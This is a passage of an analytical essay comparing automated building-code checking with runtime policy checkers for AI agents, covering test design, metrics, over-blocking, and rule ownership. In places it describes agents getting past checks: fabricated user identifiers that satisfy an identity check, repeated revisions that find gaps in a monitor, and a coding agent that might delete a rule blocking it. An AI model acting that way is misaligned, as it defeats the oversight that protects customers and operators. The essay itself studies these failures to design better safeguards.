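1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

The average task would have two false alarms. For a task to have only a 5% chance of any false alarm, each check could raise one only about once in 3,900 times.

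Real checks aren't independent. If a rule handles one field incorrectly, it will misfire on every call that uses the field, so false alarms will cluster in certain tasks. Fewer than 87% of tasks would then have a false alarm, but the affected tasks might fail every time.

The same arithmetic applies to a building model with thousands of objects, but there the reviewer gets all the false alarms in one list and can cross them out. An agent encounters them one at a time, often when it has already made half of its changes. Suppose it is moving a passenger to another flight. It cancels the old booking, and then a faulty check blocks the new one. The passenger now has no flight, although every action the agent completed was allowed. Checking both steps before taking the first would have avoided this. So would booking the new flight before cancelling the old one, if the airline permits it.

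Studies disagree about how well agents cope with being blocked, whether rightly or wrongly. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge each action of customer-service agents and send back those that broke the policy. The judge intervened in up to 94% of runs, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation. (The abstract gives the 94% as a share of unsafe actions, and Dantas and colleagues repeat this, but the metric Sah and colleagues define counts runs.) After a block, the larger model still finished the task at most 21% of the time, and in the harder retail tasks recovery fell to almost zero.

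Other experiments found that blocking helped. When Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE with three much stronger models, the success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and slightly, from 86.3% to 87.4%, on retail tasks. In the airline tests of Yu and colleagues, violating calls fell from 234 to 3, partly because the agent made far fewer changes (116 instead of 353). It didn't complete fewer tasks, though, so most of the changes it no longer made were probably unnecessary or wrong. But *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) measured such gates on the same family of tasks and found no significant effect.

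The model is probably the main reason for the difference. Sah and colleagues used two small open models, with 9 and 20 billion parameters, both as the agent and as its judge. A capable agent that learns exactly which condition failed can often find a permitted way to finish. It isn't safe to assume that a small, cheap model can do the same, and many companies will be tempted to use one for routine work.

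### Revising until the check passes

Designers also adapt to checkers. In Singapore they can test a model before submitting it and revise it until nothing fails, which is mostly what the authority wants. But passing on the sixth attempt is weaker evidence of compliance than passing on the first, because designers who revise repeatedly find gaps in the checker as well as faults in the design.

This can happen without any intention to cheat. If a checker catches 90% of the plans that break a certain rule, each such plan has a 10% chance of getting through. If an agent tries five different plans of this kind and the checker's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A designer might need weeks for five revisions, while an agent may need less than a minute. An official may also notice a building design that the software passed by mistake,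 whereas an agent's call runs once it passes.

Actions that get through often satisfy the encoded rule but not its purpose. Sah and colleagues found that most violations by their more successful agents involved made-up user identifiers, which got the agents past a required check meant to establish who the customer was. Encoding more of the purpose helps. For example, the in-car assistant may only use identifiers it has already seen in a tool result, and one of Soteria's rules requires the refund amount to come from the reservation. But someone has to think of each such condition, and some will be missed.

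Detailed feedback makes the problem harder to avoid. When Sapien blocks an agent, it returns the argument that failed and the code of the condition. This helps an honest agent correct a mistake, but it also shows a hijacked agent exactly where the limit is. Tiffany and colleagues allowed for this by giving the policy to the simulated attacker in their security tests. A checker that is safe only if the agent doesn't know the rules would be a poor one anyway, since agents usually have the policy in their instructions.

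A limit on attempts is more useful, provided the system responds sensibly when it reaches the limit. Bhat and colleagues allow five corrections and then return no answer. Sah and colleagues' system accepts the agent's last proposal after three attempts so that the experiment can continue, and counts any resulting violation. The in-car system releases one final revision without checking it. Returning no answer is the only acceptable option of the three when an action can't be undone.

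Several blocked actions in a row are also a good reason to stop the task and ask a person, because either the rule is wrong or the agent is trying to do something it shouldn't. The company should check whether some finished traces meet the rule's purpose, without telling the agent the result, so that the agent can't revise its work to satisfy the check.

### Where agents are easier to check than buildings

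In some ways an agent is a better subject for automated checking than a building, mainly because of the record it can leave. After the AutoCodes trial, nobody could say what the 13 offices had looked at. An agent's trace can contain every call, result and verdict, as long as all its actions go through the monitor. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested rules about sequences on recorded runs, without running an agent. One benchmark alone had published 36,700 such runs. The paper also found that existing records don't always show where a piece of data came from, which is information that rules about an agent's history need.

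Recorded runs also make it easy to test a rule before enforcing it. Yu and colleagues replayed their rules over the traces of an unrestricted agent and found one that would have refused 95.9% of the calls to a certain tool in runs that had completed the task. The rule was formally sound but would have made the agent useless for that job. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) similarly tests a proposed policy change on past events that the old policy judged correctly, to see which verdicts the change would make wrong. Replay shows the first call that a new rule would have blocked, but not what the agent would have done next.

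Agents can revise and resubmit a rejected plan with little effort. With ready-made sub-plans, just under half of Soteria's plans passed verification at the first attempt, and 96% passed within the retry limit. Designers could not revise a building that often, and the authority would not want to read every version. FORGE takes less than a millisecond to decide on a typical call, so there is little reason to check only a sample of calls.

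The company can also limit what the agent can do, whereas a building authority can't stop an architect from drawing a staircase without a handrail. Tiffany and colleagues removed a tool that ran arbitrary Python code and limited the command line to named commands, which left the agent unable to do a few tasks that needed more. If a shop's refund tool has no field for the destination and always refunds the original card, the agent can't send the money elsewhere and the checker doesn't need a rule about it. A prepaid account holding $500 limits spending even if the checker fails, although somebody has to refill it.

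Tools can also make steps easier to reverse. The company can keep deleted files in a folder for 30 days before erasing them, hold emails for ten minutes before sending them, and release payments once a day. During these delays, a check on the finished trace can still prevent harm, and a person has time to look at anything doubtful. A delay is a nuisance for a customer who wants a refund at once, and it doesn't work for every action. Reading a confidential file can't be undone, for example, so the checker has to decide before the agent opens it.

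## Testing the checker before relying on it

If a rule never flags anything, either nobody is breaking it or the checker misses the violations. To find out which, someone has to run the checker on cases with known verdicts and count its mistakes. Researchers have recently run many such tests on building designs and agents' actions, but several of the figures they report don't measure accuracy.

### Checking functions written by a language model

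Fuchs and colleagues tested whether a language model can write checks that work on buildings it hasn't seen. Their agent wrote a Python function for each of 16 building rules. Each function reads an IFC file and returns the identifiers of the elements that break the rule. The functions run without the language model, so they give the same answer every time, and a person can inspect their code.

The researchers divided 12 building models into three sets of four:

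- **Training.** The agent saw these models together with the right answers. It could write and run code up to 15 times before handing in a function.
- **Validation.** The software ran the function on four other models. If the function made mistakes, a second agent looked for the cause and passed on a hint, without naming the elements that the function had got wrong. The first agent could then try again, up to twice.
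- **Test.** The software ran the final function on the last four models, which had played no part in writing it.

Without this separation, a function could get full marks by simply listing the faulty elements in the buildings the agent had seen.

The reference answers came from Solibri, the commercial checker, so the scores measure agreement with another program. The agent ran on GLM-4.7, chosen partly for its low price. Stronger models would probably do better, so the results don't show the limit of what language models can do.

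### What F1 measures

The main score in the experiment is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged elements that really break the rule. Recall is the share of violations that the function flags. If a function finds *TP* violations, raises *FP* false alarms and misses *FN* violations, then

precision = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*),

recall = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*),

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*).

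F1 is 1 if the function makes no mistakes and 0 if it finds none of the violations. It doesn't count the elements that the function correctly leaves unflagged. This is sensible for buildings because most elements comply with most rules, so a function that flags nothing could still classify 99% of them correctly.

The precision and recall that Fuchs and colleagues report imply these counts for four of the rules on the test buildings:

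| Rule | Violations | Missed | False alarms | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doors and windows are on the same floor as their wall | 18 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Stair treads are at least 280 mm deep | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Stair risers are between 100 and 180 mm high | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0.46 |
| Spaces of 50 m² or more have at least two doors | 25 | 21 | 1 | 0.27 |

The riser function found all three violations but also raised seven false alarms. A function that found three of ten violations and raised no false alarms would have the same F1 score, 0.46 (6/13). A plan reviewer could cross out seven false alarms in a few minutes, but might never discover seven missed violations. F1 therefore can't show on its own whether a checker is safe to use.

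Averaged over the rules, the scores were:

| F1 | Training | Validation | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class 1 (3 rules) | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| Class 2 (7 rules) | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Class 3 (6 rules) | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| All 16 rules | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Surprisingly, Class 1, which should be the easiest, did worse on the test buildings than Class 2. But Class 1 has only three rules, and the function for one of them, on floor slab thickness, scored zero. If that function had scored full marks, the class average would have been 0.71.

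### How an average can hide a failure

The slab rule requires a thickness between 0.30 and 1.0 m. Fuchs and colleagues report two test scores for it, 0.75 and 0.00, and both are correct.

The test set contained three slabs that broke the rule, all in the same building, and the function found none of them. In the other three buildings every slab complied and the function flagged nothing, for which the scoring gives full marks. The average over the four buildings is therefore

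(1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75.

The other score is F1 calculated from the pooled counts for all four buildings. With no violations found, *TP* is 0, so F1 is 0. A function that returned an empty list for every building would also have averaged 0.75. Fuchs and colleagues use the pooled score as their main measure and warn that compliant buildings inflate the average.

Pooling doesn't help when none of the buildings contains a violation. This was the case for four rules in validation, and their functions all scored 1.00 by flagging nothing. Three of those functions then scored 0.00 on the test buildings. One of those three checked the distance between two doors in series. It had found none of the eight violations in the training buildings, where the agent could see the answers, but after its perfect validation score the software saved it without asking for another attempt.

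These free marks also affect the overall result. Fuchs and colleagues take the nearly equal training and validation scores (0.55 and 0.54) as a sign that the feedback helped the functions work on other buildings. Without the rules for which a set had no violations, the averages are 0.55 for training, 0.39 for validation and 0.43 for test. So the functions seem to have done worse on buildings outside the training set. The difference between 0.39 and 0.43 means little, since the two averages don't cover quite the same rules.

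A score based on few violations can mislead in the same way. The function for the wheelchair turning circle scored 1.00 on the test buildings. Fuchs and colleagues explain the score by saying that fitting a circle into a floor plan needs no assumptions about a particular model. But the test buildings contained only two violations, and in validation the function had found one of 22. The function for doors and windows has much better support, because it found all 33 violations across the three sets without a false alarm.

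### Why the functions failed

The slab function failed on one test model because the thickness was stored under its German name, "Dicke", which the function didn't check. The riser function failed because it found a property with the right name but the wrong content. One model gave a riser height of 0.55 m, which is far too high for a stair, while another value in the same file put the maximum at 0.18 m.

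Other functions relied on links that some models lack. IFC can record which walls and doors border a space, and the function for large spaces followed those links to count each space's doors. Where the links were missing, it couldn't count the doors.

Rough geometry was the most common cause and affected seven rules. The agent often replaced a shape with a simpler one, such as the smallest box that contains it. For an L-shaped room, that box includes floor from the room next door, so a function may find enough clear space when the room doesn't have it. Such shortcuts can work on the training buildings but fail on others.

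Some of the errors counted against the agent may not be real mistakes. One Solibri rule looks for components that are wrongly inside a space, but it also flags spaces that don't properly touch the slab below. The agent had to guess this second condition from a few examples, and a function that checked only the condition in the rule's name would score lower.

A company that runs an agent has an advantage here because it usually controls its own tools and can keep the field names fixed. But a check written for one set of tools can still fail on another, as seems to have happened with the hospital policy.

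### Why a block rate isn't accuracy

Mondl and colleagues generated Cedar rules from the 88-rule hospital policy and evaluated them by replaying recorded runs of an agent. In the "raw" runs, the agent could make only general-purpose web requests. In the "baseline" runs, it had eight specific tools, and in the "guardrail" runs, it had the same tools plus the 23 checks that Hong and colleagues had written by hand.

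In the guardrail version, the Cedar rules blocked 167 of 300 runs on ordinary tasks (55.7%), including 85 of the 86 in which the agent tried to write to a record. The hand-written checks had already prevented every violation they covered, so Mondl and colleagues say the 55.7% measures violations of the parts of the policy those checks didn't cover.

That is true only if every block was right, and they don't report labels showing which runs should have gone through. Three invented sets of labels show how much this leaves open:

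| | Set A | Set B | Set C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs that really broke the policy | 160 | 20 | 160 |
| Rightly blocked | 150 | 20 | 60 |
| Wrongly blocked | 17 | 147 | 107 |
| Missed | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Block rate | 55.7% | 55.7% | 55.7% |

With the first set of labels, the checker is good. With the second, it catches everything it should but also stops more than half of the legitimate work. With the third, it is worse than having no checker.

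Some blocks appear to be wrong. One Cedar rule, which fired 280 times, requires every order for a test or service that states a priority to be marked "stat", meaning urgent. The hospital policy contains no such requirement and forbids the agent to mark orders as urgent unless the user asks. The rule comes from the software that Hong and colleagues built around the benchmark. Mondl and colleagues had a language model copy such constraints so that they could compare the two systems fairly, and they label the copied rules clearly. But these rules account for 917 of the 2,758 firings, or a third, and the block rates include them.

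The agent's success rate also suggests that the rules wrongly blocked some runs. Hong and colleagues report that their agent completed 67% of the ordinary tasks in the guardrail version. If Mondl and colleagues replayed the same runs, as the matching conditions suggest, about 200 of those runs were successful. Only 133 runs got past the Cedar rules, so the rules would have blocked at least 67 successful ones.

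A successful run can still break the policy, however. *PROBE* (2026), a system that searches for policy violations by agents, assesses compliance separately from success. An airline agent that quotes an itinerary without the fare class and the cancellation terms breaks a disclosure rule even if the customer gets the right ticket. *PolicyGuard* (2026) measures "near misses", in which the agent reaches the right result but skips a required step, such as reading a reservation's details before cancelling it. Without a verifier, the near-miss rate was 33.8% for GPT 5.4, 18.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14.7% for Sonnet 4.6. Some of the 67 blocks may therefore have been right, and someone would have to read the runs to find out how many.

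The Cedar rules probably also missed violations. In the raw version, their block rate was lower than the rate of unsafe runs that Hong and colleagues found, at 30.3% against 39.0% on ordinary tasks and 72.0% against 78.0% on tasks designed to provoke violations. Mondl and colleagues nevertheless describe the block rate as "consistently higher". On the ordinary tasks, at least 26 runs that Hong and colleagues counted as unsafe must have passed the Cedar rules. Some of these may not be real violations, because Hong and colleagues also count a run as unsafe if the agent can't supply the information that a check needs. But many of the Cedar rules name specific tools that the raw version doesn't have, and if they missed violations for that reason, it would be the same kind of failure as "Dicke".

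### Blocked runs without a write

Mondl and colleagues also argue that 55.7% understates their result, because many tasks only look things up and a run without a write is "unblockable by construction". Their tables contradict this. In the guardrail version, the rules blocked 167 runs, of which 85 contained a write. The other 82 are 38% of the 214 runs without a write. The baseline version had 94 blocked runs without a write.

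One of the published rules blocks searches for more than 50 records, another blocks calls about a second patient in the same session, and a third blocks any call made straight after a tool returns an error. The third rule fired 346 times. The policy tells the agent to stop and report errors, but this rule also blocks a harmless second search with a corrected date.

So the argument for looking only at runs with writes fails, and the 82 blocked lookups need a separate explanation. If most of them were harmless, doctors would have gone without information they were entitled to see.

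### Other results for language models

COMcheck, a US Department of Energy program, checks building designs against energy codes. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Building Code Review*, connected it to language models and asked them how much lighting power a 2022 standard allows in a 500 m² bank. The right answer is 3,019 watts. Without COMcheck, the models' answers included 5,400, 5,500 and 7,585 watts, even when they could search the text of the standard. Larger models often took the number from a table meant for a different kind of assessment. When a model passed the question to COMcheck, it got the right answer every time.

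This demonstration supports letting a model prepare the question and a conventional program decide, but it used only one question and did not test accuracy. COMcheck also checks only the rules that someone has encoded in it, and the model still has to give it the right inputs. Wan and colleagues mention a problem with converting units. The standard's limit is 25,000 square feet in the American edition and 2,300 m² in the metric edition, but 25,000 square feet is about 2,323 m². A building of 2,310 m² is therefore over the limit in the metric edition and under it in the American one. The agent simply converts the units, so it could apply the wrong requirement to such a building.

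A "success rate" may not measure whether a checker's verdicts are correct. In *Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling*, Madireddy, Kim and colleagues (2025) had language models write scripts for 12 rules and tried them on two buildings. They compared eight models on five of the rules and reported success rates between 0% and 76.7%. The rate is the share of attempts that produced a script that ran without an error, so a script that runs but gives the wrong answer counts as a success.

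Their first example may be such a script. The rule sets a minimum width of 36 inches for a *required exit*. The script applied it to every door in a family house and reported nine violations, including seven doors 30 inches wide. Some of these are probably ordinary doors between rooms, which the rule doesn't cover. Madireddy and colleagues tested models that are now old. Current ones would need fewer attempts to produce a script that runs, but that wouldn't show whether the script checks the right doors.

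Partial credit can also hide wrong verdicts. Xiao and colleagues report a score of 84.3% for their fire-safety system, but that score counts partly right answers as half right, and only about 80% of the 679 answers were fully right. On the 137 questions that asked whether something in a building complied, 75.2% of answers were right, 10.9% partly right and 13.9% wrong. Half marks are reasonable for an explanation, but not for a verdict. In one of the scoring examples, the question is whether larger rooms *automatically* need more exit doors. The right answer is no, because the number of doors depends on how many people the room holds. An answer that began with "yes" got half marks because it then described the role of occupancy correctly.

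### A test protocol

These problems are avoidable, mostly by choosing the cases more carefully. The following steps apply to a checker for buildings or for agents:

1. **Check that the labels follow from the written rules.** *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models build agents, had a model judge this for its own labels. In one task 59 of 60 labels followed from the policy, but in a compliance task only 28 of 50 did, mainly because the labels came from an older dataset with broader definitions. Some of the other 22 may be mistakes by the judge. A checker that applied the policy perfectly could still lose marks on the rest.
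2. **Set aside unseen cases.** Keep back whole buildings or whole tasks, because elements of one building share the same property names and quirks. Include at least one building from a different design program, or one tool that the rule's author didn't have in mind. Once somebody changes the checker because of a case, that case is no longer unseen.
3. **Seed violations.** Take a compliant case and change one fact so that it breaks exactly one rule. Do this several times for every rule, with some changes just past the limit and some far beyond it. If software generates the violations, set a quota for each rule, because *PROBE* notes that a search with a simple reward keeps finding the same easy omissions.
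4. **Include compliant cases.** Some should be just inside the limit, some should use each exception, and some should be ordinary work that has little to do with the rule.
5. **Change the form but keep the facts.** Rename "thickness" to "Dicke", or have the doctor write "go ahead" instead of "yes". The verdict should stay the same, or become "unknown" if the checker can't read the new form.
6. **Compare the checker with two trivial ones,** one that passes everything and one that blocks everything. Passing everything would have matched the slab function's average of 0.75, and blocking every write would have caught all 86 of the hospital runs with a write.
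7. **Report misses and false alarms separately,** for each rule and each class of rules, along with the number of violations and compliant cases behind them. Count "unknown" verdicts on their own, since otherwise a checker can avoid mistakes by never deciding.

The hospital's rule 5.1, which requires the user to confirm the exact content of a write, shows why steps 3 and 4 need some imagination. Going by the code and comments that Mondl and colleagues published, their version of the rule would give these verdicts:

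| Test case | Right verdict | Cedar version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent places an order without asking | block | block |
| The agent restates the patient's record number and date of birth, the doctor confirms an order for 5 mg, and the agent orders 50 mg | block | allow |
| The agent restates the patient's name and date of birth and the exact order, the doctor confirms, and the agent places it | allow | block |
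| The agent reads the medication list without asking | allow | allow |

The second case is the miss described in the section on translating rules. The third is a false alarm, because the policy seems to accept a name and date of birth, while the program that sets the flag also requires the record number. A tester would probably think of the first and last cases before the others, and testing only those two would reveal no errors in the rule.

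### How many cases a test needs

Suppose that a checker misses a share *m* of the violations of some rule. If the violations are independent, the chance that it catches all *n* of them in a test is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that would still produce a perfect result 5% of the time is therefore

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Violations in the test, all caught | The true miss rate could still be |
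| --- | --- |
| 2 | 78% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

The perfect score for the wheelchair circle is based on two violations, and the one for doors and windows on 18. Real violations also aren't independent. All three faulty slabs were in one building, so they tested the function on only one way of storing the thickness. Seeding 300 violations in an agent's recorded runs is usually easy, because software can make the edits, but the violations should come from many different tasks.

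False alarms add up over a long task, so a test should count them per run as well as per call. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), which tests a guard for agents, measures over-blocking as the share of harmless runs that the guard flags. The guard rechecks each suspected violation before flagging the run, which should remove some false alarms but may also dismiss real violations. A test should measure the rates of false alarms and missed violations with the recheck switched on and off.

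The policy's owner should set the acceptable rates of misses and false alarms for each rule before anyone sees the results, based on how much harm a miss would do. A hospital might require a dosage check to catch all of 300 seeded errors but let it wrongly stop one legitimate order in 20. For a rule about the format of notes, it could accept far more misses but hardly any false alarms. If a rule fails, its translator should get a description of the fault and new examples of it, but not the unseen cases, because the team will need them for the next test.

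## Putting the checker into service and keeping it current

A checker that does well in tests still needs people who use it in their regular work and an owner who updates it when the rules change. Many building checkers failed at this stage. Singapore's record is the most useful to study because its government has been trying to automate code checking since 1995 and can require designers to take part.

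### Singapore's three attempts

Singapore's Ministry of National Development launched CORENET (Construction and Real Estate Network) in 1995. One part of it let designers submit documents online to several authorities, and another was supposed to check the plans. The first checker, BP-Expert, did not succeed. AECbytes blames its reliance on two-dimensional drawings, proprietary technology, limited coverage of the code, poor performance and inability to handle inconsistent data.

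Work on the replacement, e-PlanCheck, began in September 2000. *Automated Building Code Compliance Checking* gives 2002 as the date of the switch from drawings to IFC models, but in 2005 AECbytes was still describing pilot projects before a full public release. Officials could open the model in a viewer and verify the software's results themselves, so those results were not final.

Singapore's automated checking had also not come into full use, according to Sun and Kim (2026), whose review of seven countries, *Global Advancements in BIM-Based Building E-Permit System Adoption*, cites a 2021 article on this point. By then Singapore had been receiving models for years. Nine agencies accepted architectural models from January 2010, and by 2015 every new building over 5,000 m² needed one. PUB (2020), the national water agency, opened its own portal where designers could test a model against the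 agency's code before submitting it, and aimed to return results within 24 hours.

The third attempt, CORENET X, started in 2018 and mainly changes how the agencies work together. A project goes through a few joint reviews (gateways) and gets no approval until every agency has cleared it. Automated checking has come second. The *CORENET X Implementation Plan* (2023), a circular from the building and planning authorities (BCA and URA), left the Model Checker for "later phases". BCA's *Technological Enablers* describes it as under development for straightforward requirements, such as geometric ones.

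According to CORENET X, the Model Checker has three stages:

1. A file check rejects corrupted files and outdated versions of IFC.
2. A quality check looks for missing properties, and for models from different disciplines that don't line up on the site.
3. A regulatory check tests selected rules, such as those on headroom and the size of bicycle parking spaces.

This order addresses one of BP-Expert's problems by catching much of the bad data before any rule runs. If the third stage reports a violation, the qualified person still has to confirm compliance.

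But in June 2026, CORENET X's *About Submission Portal* still described the Model Checker as covering only the quality check, with regulatory checks to follow. A separate checker for the 2025 accessibility code, which Solibri and the local firm AcePLP developed with BCA, was in public beta from November 2025 to May 2026. So 31 years after CORENET's launch, the national portal apparently still had no automated regulatory check in general service.

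The government has also repeatedly changed who must use CORENET X. Sun and Kim give April 2025 as the date for all new projects. A later fact sheet, *Construction demand to remain strong for 2025*, set October 2025 for projects of at least 30,000 m² and October 2026 for the rest. Some firms had asked for more time, and smaller consultancies had not had enough projects to practise on.

A July 2026 circular covering over 140 projects reported savings of up to two months, though the typical saving may be much smaller. The savings are for the whole approval process, and automated checks of the regulations can't have produced them because the portal's checker didn't yet include any. BCA's *New study shows cost and manpower savings from Design for Maintainability measures*, an announcement that also covers CORENET X, explains that early coordination helps large projects find and resolve problems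 sooner because they deal with more agencies. For small projects, taking part may not be worthwhile, and the circular released new projects under 5,000 m² from the requirement.

A company could easily make the same mistake with its own results. If it introduces a checker for its agent in the same month that it replaces five departments' separate approvals with one shared form, the form may account for most of the time saved. It should measure the two changes separately, for instance by introducing the form a month earlier.

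### Systems that lapsed or stayed narrow

In 2006 the International Code Council produced SMARTCodes, official machine-readable versions of a few important standards, with a tool for managing amendments. Having the organisation that wrote the rules also encode them was close to ideal in principle, but development ended in 2010 for lack of funding.

CSIRO, Australia's national research organisation, announced DesignCheck in 2006, a year after sales of its older expert system, BCAider, ended. By 2013 nobody had used DesignCheck commercially and CSIRO had no plans to develop it further. Dimyadi and Amor don't explain why. But BCAider had been on sale for 14 years with older technology, so DesignCheck's technology probably wasn't the deciding factor.

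COMcheck, which covers only energy standards, has lasted even though its criteria are hard-coded. The US Department of Energy manages the program and controls amendments to the standards, according to Dimyadi and Amor, so the department at least knows when an update is due. The narrow scope probably helps too, since there are fewer rules to maintain and many of them are calculations.

Britain's attempt at automated checking stopped before it had a product. The D-COM network's 2019 report, *Digitisation of Requirements, Regulations and Compliance Checking Processes in the Built Environment*, set out a plan to bring the country to the verge of mass use by 2025. The Centre for Digital Built Britain, which published the report, closed in September 2022. Thomas Beach of Cardiff University, which led the network, told Construction Management that "everything stopped" when the grant for later work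 ended. The government had expected industry to take over the funding.

*Lessons Learned on Adopting Automated Compliance Checking in the AEC Industry* (2023) examined such attempts more systematically, through 18 interviews with 20 experts from eight countries. It identified the 12 factors that most influence adoption and concluded that governments should support adoption with funding, policies and incentives. This fits what happened with SMARTCodes and in Britain. Singapore's experience suggests that government support isn't enough, though, and interviews can't show how much difference it makes.

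The regulators and experts whom Fuchs and colleagues interviewed in 2025 also named inconsistencies as a challenge. Better software could help with those, but someone with authority has to decide how to balance automation with human oversight.

An agent's checker can lapse in the same way. A team builds it for a launch, the project budget ends, and within a year its rules are out of date because the tools and the policy have changed. Its upkeep therefore needs a permanent budget and a named person responsible for it from the start.

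### Advisory or blocking

The D-COM network distinguishes three ways of using a checker. An advisory checker informs the designer, a creative checker helps produce the design, and a decisive checker determines whether the design complies. Singapore's Model Checker is advisory. The checker for the in-car assistant, described in the section on sequences, is partly creative because it gives the assistant the missing calls to add to its draft.

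For an agent, the decision is whether a rule should only record a violation or stop the call. The company can make this choice separately for each rule, and a trial in advisory mode gives it the numbers it needs. Suppose that a rule flags 50 of 10,000 calls in two weeks, and that people who read the 50 find ten real violations. Blocking a legitimate call costs $20. Over those two weeks, blocking would have cost

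40 × $20 = $800.

If each violation does $500 of harm, blocking would have prevented $5,000 of harm, so the rule should block. At $10 each, blocking would have prevented only $100, so the rule should stay advisory until somebody reduces the false alarms.

The trial can't show violations the rule missed, so people should also read a sample of the calls it didn't flag. A company shouldn't run an advisory trial on live actions that could seriously hurt someone. A hospital testing a dosage rule could instead have a pharmacist approve every order during the trial and compare the pharmacist's decisions with the checker's.

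A designer who ignores a warning from Singapore's checker still has to get past the agencies' reviewers. An AI agent's call goes through immediately, so an advisory rule gives no protection unless someone reads the log and acts on the warning.

### Who owns the encoded rules

Dimyadi and Amor argue that the government department that produces a standard should ideally also publish and maintain its machine-readable version. Anyone else who encodes it has to notice each amendment and revise the encoding by hand.

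They found that even e-PlanCheck hard-coded regulations. Its underlying platform, FORNAX, kept building objects separate from building-code requirements, so other countries could replace Singapore's rules with their own, as a pilot in Norway did. But replacing a rule still took a developer, and an official who spotted an error couldn't correct it.

For an agent's policy, at least four people or teams may have a claim to the encoded rules:

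| Who | What they should control |
| --- | --- |
| The policy's owner, such as a hospital's privacy officer | What each rule means, and approval of every change to its encoding |
| The engineer who writes the rules | How the code expresses that meaning |
| The developers of the tools | The names and contents of the fields that the rules read |
| The supplier of the checking software | The engine that runs the rules, but not the rules |

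The policy's owner needs a version of the rules they can read, such as marked-up text or a set of decided cases, because approving code they don't understand is only a formality. The company should also be able to export its rules in a documented format. If it can't, its checker could shut down when the supplier's funding ends, as SMARTCodes did when the Code Council's funding ended.

The agent shouldn't be able to change the rules, even when it is a good programmer. A coding agent with access to the policy folder could treat the rule that blocks it as a bug and delete it. The agent can propose a change, which the owner reviews like any other.

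### What each verdict should report

One of the D-COM network's scenarios shows what a useful report would look like. A building manager checks three contractors' proposals for refurbishing a student residence. One proposal omits the self-closing mechanism of the main doors, and another has a substandard finish on the internal doors. The software drafts an email to each of these two bidders that cites the exact regulation, clause and phrases, lists the bidder's own values, and includes a reply form. The manager approves the emails and carries on with the third proposal. In Singapore, BCA similarly plans to attach reviewers' comments to the relevant objects in the model.

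An agent's checker can do the same. If the doctor confirmed an order for 5 mg and the agent tries to order 50 mg, a good verdict on the hospital's confirmation rule would be:

```
Verdict:     block
Rule:        5.1, version 3, in force since 1 October
Wording:     "explicit confirmation of the exact intended content"
Facts:       confirmed dose 5 mg (message 14)
             proposed dose 50 mg (this call)
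Not known:   nothing
To proceed:  correct the dose, or ask the doctor to confirm 50 mg
To object:   privacy officer, reference 2041
```

The rule's wording lets a reader judge whether the rule covers the case, and the facts let them see whether the checker read the trace correctly. Without the version number, nobody could reconstruct the verdict after the rule changes. A program can fill in all these fields from the encoded rule and the trace. A language model could write a friendlier explanation for the doctor, but the record should hold the facts the program used, because a plausible explanation written afterwards may differ from the real reason for the block.

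The checker also needs to keep records of the plans it passes. If a patient complains that the agent opened their file, the hospital has to be able to show which rule allowed it and what facts the decision was based on. The D-COM network wanted this kind of audit trail to show who was responsible for each step and where the data came from.

### Exceptions and appeals

A doctor may object to a blocked call because they think the checker is wrong or that this case warrants an exception to the rule, and these objections need different procedures.

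The doctor needs a way to appeal when the checker is wrong. Someone compares the verdict with the policy, either upholds the verdict or corrects the rule, and adds the disputed case to the test set. Releasing only the one blocked call would leave the faulty rule in place. After correcting a rule, the team should also search the log for similar verdicts and apply the correction to everyone else the same error blocked.

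The doctor needs an exception when the rule shouldn't apply. For example, an unconscious patient might arrive without an appointment, and the checker would block the agent from opening the record. The doctor could override the block by giving a reason, and the override would cover only that patient for, say, four hours. The privacy officer would review it the next day. The log would still show that the action broke the ordinary rule and who allowed it.

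Most exceptions should have approval beforehand, but emergencies can justify a review afterward. An agent must not be able to grant itself an exception, and a user should not be able to waive a rule that protects somebody else. For instance, a customer can reasonably decline a second confirmation for a purchase on their own account, but can't waive another customer's privacy.

The D-COM network also wanted the authorities to record departures from the rules and use them to improve the regulations. Ten exceptions granted for the same reason suggest that the rule needs a new clause. But if one person granted nearly all of them, they may reflect that person's judgment rather than a problem with the rule.

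People who never saw the agent also need a way to appeal. A patient whose record the agent wrongly opened has no blocked call to appeal against and may not know that anything happened. The hospital would have to tell the patient, or at least let patients see who has used their records.

### When a rule changes

In Singapore, a project team that changes an approved design has to submit the amended plans and clear the relevant gateways again, according to BCA's *New Regulatory Approval Process*. *Technological Enablers* adds a comparison between the new model and the approved one, which should help reviewers concentrate on what has changed. A checker needs similar treatment whenever its rules change, and also when something that they depend on changes:

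| What changed | What to test again |
| --- | --- |
| The wording of a rule | That rule, and any rule that overrides it or that it overrides |
| The definition of a fact | Every rule that uses the fact |
| A tool or one of its fields | Every rule that reads calls to that tool |
| The owner's reading of a rule | The labels on old cases first, and then the rule |
| The agent's language model | False alarms and completed tasks, in new runs |

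The second row is easy to miss. In the Cedar version of the hospital policy, the rule on confirming a write and the rule on restating the patient's identity depend on the same flag. An engineer who improves the flag for the first rule also changes how the second works, even though its text stays the same. A list of the facts each rule uses would show this dependency, and software can produce one from the encoded rules.

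The last row needs new runs because recorded ones show only what the old model did. A new model may call the tools in a different order or word its confirmations differently, so a checker that used to work well can start blocking good work even if no one has changed its rules.

An amendment also needs a starting date and a decision about work in progress. Suppose a company lowers its agent's daily spending limit from $500 to $300 at noon, when the agent has already spent $400. The new rule would block every further payment that day, including the second half of a booking the agent has begun. The company could apply the new limit from midnight, or let tasks that started before noon finish under the old one. A rule that closes a dangerous gap should take effect at once, and a person should sort out the interrupted tasks.

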